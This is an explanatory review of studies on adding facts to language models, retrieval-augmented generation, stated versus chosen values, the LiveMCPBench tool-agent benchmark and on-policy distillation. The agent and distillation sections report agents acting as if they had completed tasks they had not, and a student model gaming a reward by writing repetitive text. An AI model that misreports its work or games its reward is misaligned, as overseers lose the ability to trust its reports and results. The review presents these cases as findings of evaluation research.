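Developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant partly by instruction fine-tuning, which trains it on pairs of instructions and answers. Some also use this stage to teach the model medicine or law. In *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024), Ren, Cao and colleagues from the laboratory and the delivery company Meituan tested whether the facts in such data help.

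The team took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They first put each question to the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, and treated its answer as what it already believed. They then built three training sets of equal size for each model:

1. The "harmonious" set has questions that the model already answered correctly.
2. The "incompatible" set has questions that it answered wrongly, paired with the right answers.
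3. The "self-aligning" set has the same questions as the incompatible set, paired with the model's own wrong answers.

They trained four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out questions from the same source, other questions in the same field and questions from other fields. Models trained on the harmonious set scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher on average than those trained on the incompatible set, but this comparison is not quite fair because the questions in the two sets differ in difficulty. The self-aligning and incompatible sets share the same questions, and models trained on the wrong answers in the self-aligning set scored higher by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points on the three kinds of test. They scored higher in 45 of the 48 comparisons. In medicine, LLaMA-2-7B scored 37.00% on held-out questions after training on its own errors and 28.45% after training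 on the corrections.

Adding the necessary facts to each question in the incompatible set, so that the models only had to use the facts rather than learn them during training, raised average accuracy from 35.59% to 42.79% across three models. Ren and colleagues concluded that instruction fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it already knows, and works best when it does not change that knowledge. As further evidence, they compared each model's answers before and after training. For two of three models, fine-tuned versions whose answers had changed less tended to score higher, but for LLaMA-2-7B the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

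The results have another possible explanation. The model's first choice is wrong for every question in the incompatible set, so the model may learn from training to reject its first choice in general. That would lower scores in every field, as the team observed, and would fit their finding that a mixture of corrections and the model's own answers usually worked better than either alone. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against fine-tuning only on questions that a model gets wrong, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't add facts. The tests were also all multiple-choice.

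### Facts that a model can reason with

A model that can repeat a new fact may still be unable to use it. With another group, a-m-team, the laboratory studied this gap in LLaMA 3-8B. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, used continued pre-training, which trains the model on further text in the same way as before. They defined four levels of success:

- Memorisation means completing the training sentence in its original words.
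- Retrieval means answering a differently worded question about the fact.
- Reasoning means combining or comparing several new facts.
- Association means reasoning with new and old facts together.

The DeepKnowledge testbed has 26,477 facts that the model already knew and 109,860 invented ones about places like "FrankTown". Its reasoning questions chain together two kinds of operation, combination and comparison. Combination links one fact to the next. For example, if George Harrison performed a song and is a British citizen, then the song's performer is a British citizen. Comparison picks the larger or smaller of two values. A three-step question might ask whether the country of a certain person's spouse has fewer people than another country.

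The team presented every new fact 20 times but varied the form. The table gives scores for facts about invented subjects. The prompts for the reasoning questions included three examples with the reasoning written out.

| Form of the training text | Memorisation | Retrieval | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence repeated | 97.7 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrases in varied styles | 93.7 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 25.3 |
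| Paraphrases, plus one-step questions and answers | 92.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| The same, with the reasoning written out | 97.3 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |

Repeating the sentence produced nearly perfect recall of it but little else. Varying its wording let the model use the facts to answer new questions, and about four wordings were enough. Written-out reasoning helped most with longer chains, even though the training examples had only one step. For comparison, the model without this training scored 64.0 on two-step questions and 55.3 on three-step questions about facts it already knew.

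Xu and colleagues reported that written-out reasoning brought the model back to about its original level on three-step questions that mixed old and new facts. Their figures support this only for updated facts, which replace an old fact about a familiar subject. The model scored 57.3 with updated facts, 39.0 with extra facts about familiar subjects and 38.0 with facts about new subjects. More than half of the remaining errors with new subjects came from breaking the question down wrongly, while recalling the wrong fact was a leading cause of errors with updated facts.

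The experiments cover one model with eight billion parameters, one training method and two kinds of reasoning, so the exact scores may not hold for larger models. Other teams have found the same gap. On the benchmark in *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), the best models with continued pre-training scored under 2% on questions that required reasoning over updated facts. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of training task matters as well as exposure to the facts.

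Memorisation can still be a useful first step. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first learned pairs of names linked by a meaningless symbol. After training on a small part of those pairs with a meaningful prompt, they could answer ordinary questions about the rest. Tests of new knowledge have also begun to check whether the old fact has gone. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) samples several answers to each question about a replaced fact and counts a failure if any of them contains the old fact.

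## How reliable are language models in use, and how might training improve them?

The laboratory's training experiments suggest that adding facts to a model in a form it can use requires care. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged and adding passages from retrieved documents to each prompt. A company can use RAG to answer questions about today's news or its own files without training a model. But searches often return irrelevant or false documents, and the model may misread good ones.

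### Answering from imperfect documents

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how models cope with such documents. Their benchmark, RGB, starts from recent news, so that models are unlikely to know the answers from training. ChatGPT wrote questions and answers from the articles, and people checked them. The team then searched the web for each question and separated the passages that contained the answer from those that did not. By mixing the two kinds, they tested four abilities:

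- Ignoring noise: the question is who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and some of the documents are about the 2021 prize.
- Declining to answer: none of the documents contains the answer, and the model should reply that it has insufficient information.
- Combining documents: the question asks when both the ChatGPT app for iOS and the ChatGPT API came out, and the two dates may be in different places.
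- Noticing false information: the model already knows that Abdulrazak Gurnah won the 2021 literature prize, but the documents name someone else. The prompt warns that documents may contain errors.

RGB has 600 basic questions, 200 more that require combining documents, and 200 that test how models handle false information. Half are in English and half in Chinese. Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with six or seven billion parameters, giving each model five documents per question. The table shows ChatGPT's results in per cent.

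| Documents in the prompt | Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Correct | 96.33 | 95.67 |
| 80% noise | Correct | 76.00 | 70.67 |
| Only noise | Declined | 45.00 | 43.33 |
| Answer needs several documents, no noise | Correct | 55 | 63 |
| None (questions for the false-information test) | Correct | 89 | 91 |
| False documents, same questions | Correct | 9 | 17 |

ChatGPT declined at least as often as any other model, but often without using the sentence that the prompt required. Only 5.33% of its Chinese responses used that sentence, which matters if a program looks for it to decide what to do next.

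Many of the errors came from documents that were almost right. One model called Apple's headset "Apple Reality Pro", a name rumoured before launch, although another document had the real name, Vision Pro. Another answer gave Tesla's revenue from cars instead of its total revenue. On two-part questions, the same model sometimes answered only one part or used one answer for both. For example, it put France and Germany in the same 2022 World Cup group.

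The false-information scores are the most dramatic but also the hardest to interpret. RAG exists because models' knowledge is missing or outdated, so a model is usually right to rely on its documents over its memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the test because the web contains a great deal of fake news. ChatGPT had also received an explicit warning, yet it pointed out an error in only seven or eight of the 100 English questions.

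These scores are now out of date, but researchers are still working on the same weaknesses. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies false beliefs in the question itself, a cause of bad documents that RGB leaves out. Someone who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" will probably get pages that repeat the mistaken belief, because search systems look for similar text.

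To counter this, the team rewrites each training question in K ways, most of which add a false belief while leaving the correct answer unchanged. An LLM then answers every version using one candidate document at a time. Each document's score is the fraction of the K versions that the LLM answers correctly with it. A smaller model learns to predict this score, ranks the search results by it, and declines to answer if even the best document falls below a threshold. The team reports that this beats standard search and LLM-based ranking on misleading questions. However, LLMs wrote the misleading questions for both training and testing, and real users' misconceptions may be more varied.

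### Stated views and chosen actions

A model's stated opinion may also differ from the action it chooses. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the "word" question is whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. In the "deed" question, the model plays a summer-camp counsellor choosing between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. The answer options are lettered to correspond, so a consistent model picks the same letter both times.

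The pairs cover opinions (509), ethical values (500), other personal values (115) and economic theory (101). GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and two graduate students reviewed them and rewrote about 15%. The theory pairs ask for a definition and then an application of it, so a mismatch there may just mean that the model made a mistake in economics.

The consistency score is the share of pairs with matching choices, and random guessing would give 0.50. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.76, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.49. Xu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that open models gave to the two options. This second score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, so it is 1 when the probabilities are identical. The table shows both scores before and after the developers aligned each model.

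| Model | Matching choices, before → after | Similar probabilities, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.96 → 0.81 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that alignment makes the inconsistency worse, but only the second score supports this. The models' actual choices became more consistent in three of the five cases. The second score also favors undecided models: one that gives option A 51% on one question and 49% on the other scores almost 1, even though it makes opposite choices. The score therefore probably fell partly because aligned models answer more decisively.

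The team then trained several small models to reverse either their stated views or their chosen actions, using only questions without a correct answer. Whichever they trained changed readily, but the other changed much less, and a substantial share of its changes were in the wrong direction. Views that a model reversed early in a stage of training carried over to its actions more often than views that took longer to reverse.

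Adding automatically generated scenarios to the training data made models more consistent. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a consistency of 0.86 this way, compared with 0.71 when the training only repeated each question. Llama-2-7B-Chat improved from 0.53 to 0.63. Asking models to explain the belief behind their choice before answering made little difference.

Xu and colleagues interpret these results as supporting their hypothesis that a model's words draw on different knowledge from its deeds. But they did not examine the networks' internal workings, and a simpler explanation is that narrow training generalises poorly. In the laboratory's study of invented facts, a model trained on one repeated sentence could make little use of the fact in any other form.

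It is also doubtful that the test measures actions. The model answers "A" or "B" to a question about what it would do as a camp counsellor, which is closer to asking people what they would do than to watching them do it. The finding still matters to developers who check a model's values with questionnaires, because it shows that a model's answers to general questions are a poor guide to its answers about particular cases.

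Other studies of the gap between models' stated values and their actions have a similar limitation. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) also tested behavior with a forced choice between two answers. It found that 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports low agreement between stated values and actions in social scenarios, and the highest rate for any model was 0.653.

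*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with real events. Models almost always rate themselves as knowledgeable, but in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court imposed sanctions after a lawyer filed a brief citing non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. Such incidents cannot show how often a model's behaviour departs from its self-description.

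### Agents with hundreds of tools

Agents provide better evidence of what models do. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads the results until it finishes a task. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a map search or a spreadsheet editor.

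Earlier MCP benchmarks typically used about ten servers and listed every tool in the prompt. The laboratory's *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find its own tools among 527, spread over 70 servers. The benchmark has 95 everyday tasks in office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel and shopping. One is to produce a PDF report, with a word cloud, on current trends in WeChat Reading, an e-book service. Three computer science students proposed tasks and completed them with the tools, and three others checked the results and cut the list from 300 to 95.

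The agent has two commands. "Route" takes a description of the tool the agent needs and returns the five closest matches, and "execute" runs one of them. Each tool's score is ab × max(a, b), where a measures how well the description matches the tool's server and b how well it matches the tool itself, so a high score requires both to match well.

The tasks have no fixed answers because news and prices change, so another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges each attempt. It reads the task, a list of key points, the tool descriptions and the record of the agent's actions, and returns success or failure. An answer from the agent's memory counts as a failure even if it is right.

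Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 78.95% of tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 70.53% and GPT-5 on 52.63%. The other nine models scored between 30% and 49%. The two Claude models also used the most tools, about three per task, while many of the weaker models used only one.

People who checked the judge's verdicts on the two Claude models agreed with 81.05% of those on Sonnet 4 and 78.95% over both models. Together with the published success rates and F1 scores, these figures imply that the judge accepted 75 of Sonnet 4's 95 runs and 67 of Opus 4's, while people accepted 67 of Sonnet 4's and 63 of Opus 4's. Sonnet 4's lead therefore shrinks from eight tasks to four when people judge the runs. The judge accepted 26 of the 60 runs that people considered failures.

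In 45% of the disagreements, the largest group, the agent acted as if it had completed the task or had information it lacked, and the judge missed the error. In one case, the agent created the required file without finding the information that belonged in it. The judge reads only the record and does not inspect the final result. Replacing the judge with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, lowered most scores, by more than ten points for some models, but left the ranking nearly unchanged, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

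Mo and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which the judge looks for evidence of each requirement separately in the tools' raw output. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a similar benchmark, uses a close variant in which the judge checks each expected claim separately against the agent's response. A task typically passes if the average score is at least 0.75.

People also sorted the Claude models' failures by cause. In half of them, the agent asked for a suitable tool but the search did not return it. For example, when a task required converting a YouTube video to MP3, the search could miss the right tool because the tool's description said "extract audio tracks". Using a tool wrongly caused 18% of the failures, and badly formed requests caused 13%. The rest included network timeouts, after which the agent gave up.

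Mo and colleagues call tool search the main bottleneck. That is partly because their set-up relied on a small search model. Returning ten tools instead of five did not help, though, and returning only one lowered Sonnet 4's score to 64.21%. Having many tools is not necessarily a problem. In a test with GPT-5.1, *GatewayBench* (2026) increased the number of irrelevant tools from 158 to 358. With a system that shows the agent only the tools it searches for, the success rate fell only from 44.7% to 43.7%.

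The newest model in the LiveMCPBench comparison is GPT-5, from 2025. On *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 63.8%. On *MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal apps, the best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 50%. The tasks and scoring in these two benchmarks differ too much from LiveMCPBench's for a direct comparison, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

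### Training with automatic feedback

Human judgements gave the best results when the laboratory trained its Chinese reward model, but they are slow and expensive to collect. The laboratory's survey of scalable automated alignment classifies sources of training signal that need less human labelling, such as another model's judgements. Its paper on "Verifier Engineering" describes a three-step cycle in which a model searches for candidate answers, verifiers check them, and the results are used to improve the model. Both papers offer frameworks for organising methods, not evidence that a particular method works. SoFA, a training method from 2024, teaches a model to follow rules in order of priority, so that a standing rule outranks a user's request to break it.

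A more recent method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory and Xiaohongshu, studies the on-policy form, in which the student writes its own solution and the teacher assesses each token. Training lowers the sum of log(S/T) over the solution, where S is the probability the student gave to a token and T is the probability the teacher gives it. The student thus learns to avoid tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability.

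The teacher model's guidance gets worse as the student model's solution gets longer, an effect the team calls "supervision fidelity decay". The team had a student with 1.5 billion parameters begin solving competition mathematics problems and a teacher with 32 billion finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone does not explain the decline.

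The teacher's low confidence weakens the training signal. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, the logarithms differ by 6.8, which indicates a clear preference. If it gives them 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is only 0.7. With little correction from the teacher, the student drifts further from text that the teacher handles well.

The proposed remedy, Lookahead Group Reward, rewards the student model for tokens that leave the teacher model more confident about the next token than the alternatives do. Where the student is uncertain, the program tries each of the student's most likely tokens and records the teacher's confidence about the token that follows. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. To save computation, the program does this at only about 10% of positions once training has settled.

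Across five mathematics contests and a programming benchmark, the reward raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter student model from 45.78% to 48.35%, and that of a smaller student from 31.57% to 33.18%. The table shows the smaller student's average results on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, for different limits on solution length during training.

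| Maximum length in tokens | Ordinary on-policy distillation | With the lookahead reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| 9,000 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| 16,000 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| 39,000 | 35.1 | 39.3 |

The reward helps most with long solutions, as the explanation predicts, and lowers performance at the shortest length limit. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. A public model trained from the same base as the larger student, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, scored higher on average, at 50.22%. It was stronger in mathematics but weaker in programming, and its training data differed. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

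Any automatic signal can be wrong, and a model in training may learn to exploit its errors. When Liu and colleagues made the lookahead reward ten times stronger, the student learned to write repetitive text, and the 2024 AIME score fell from 46.67% to 37.08%. Repetition made the teacher more confident about the next token but didn't help solve the problem. The LiveMCPBench judge accepted 26 of 60 failed runs, so an agent trained with it as a source of rewards could similarly learn that claiming success is sometimes enough.

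Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, train agents without such a judge. Their program rewards tool calls that match a reference and scores the reasoning separately, partly by the share of its words that are keywords from the task. A model could raise that share by repeating keywords, and the team acknowledges that neither of its measures of reasoning checks the logic. Even so, the model's success rate on LiveMCPBench rose from 15.79% (15 tasks) to 26.32% (25 tasks) after training. The model trained on 70 servers and 527 tools, apparently the benchmark's own set, but it also improved on MCP-Atlas, whose servers were new to it.
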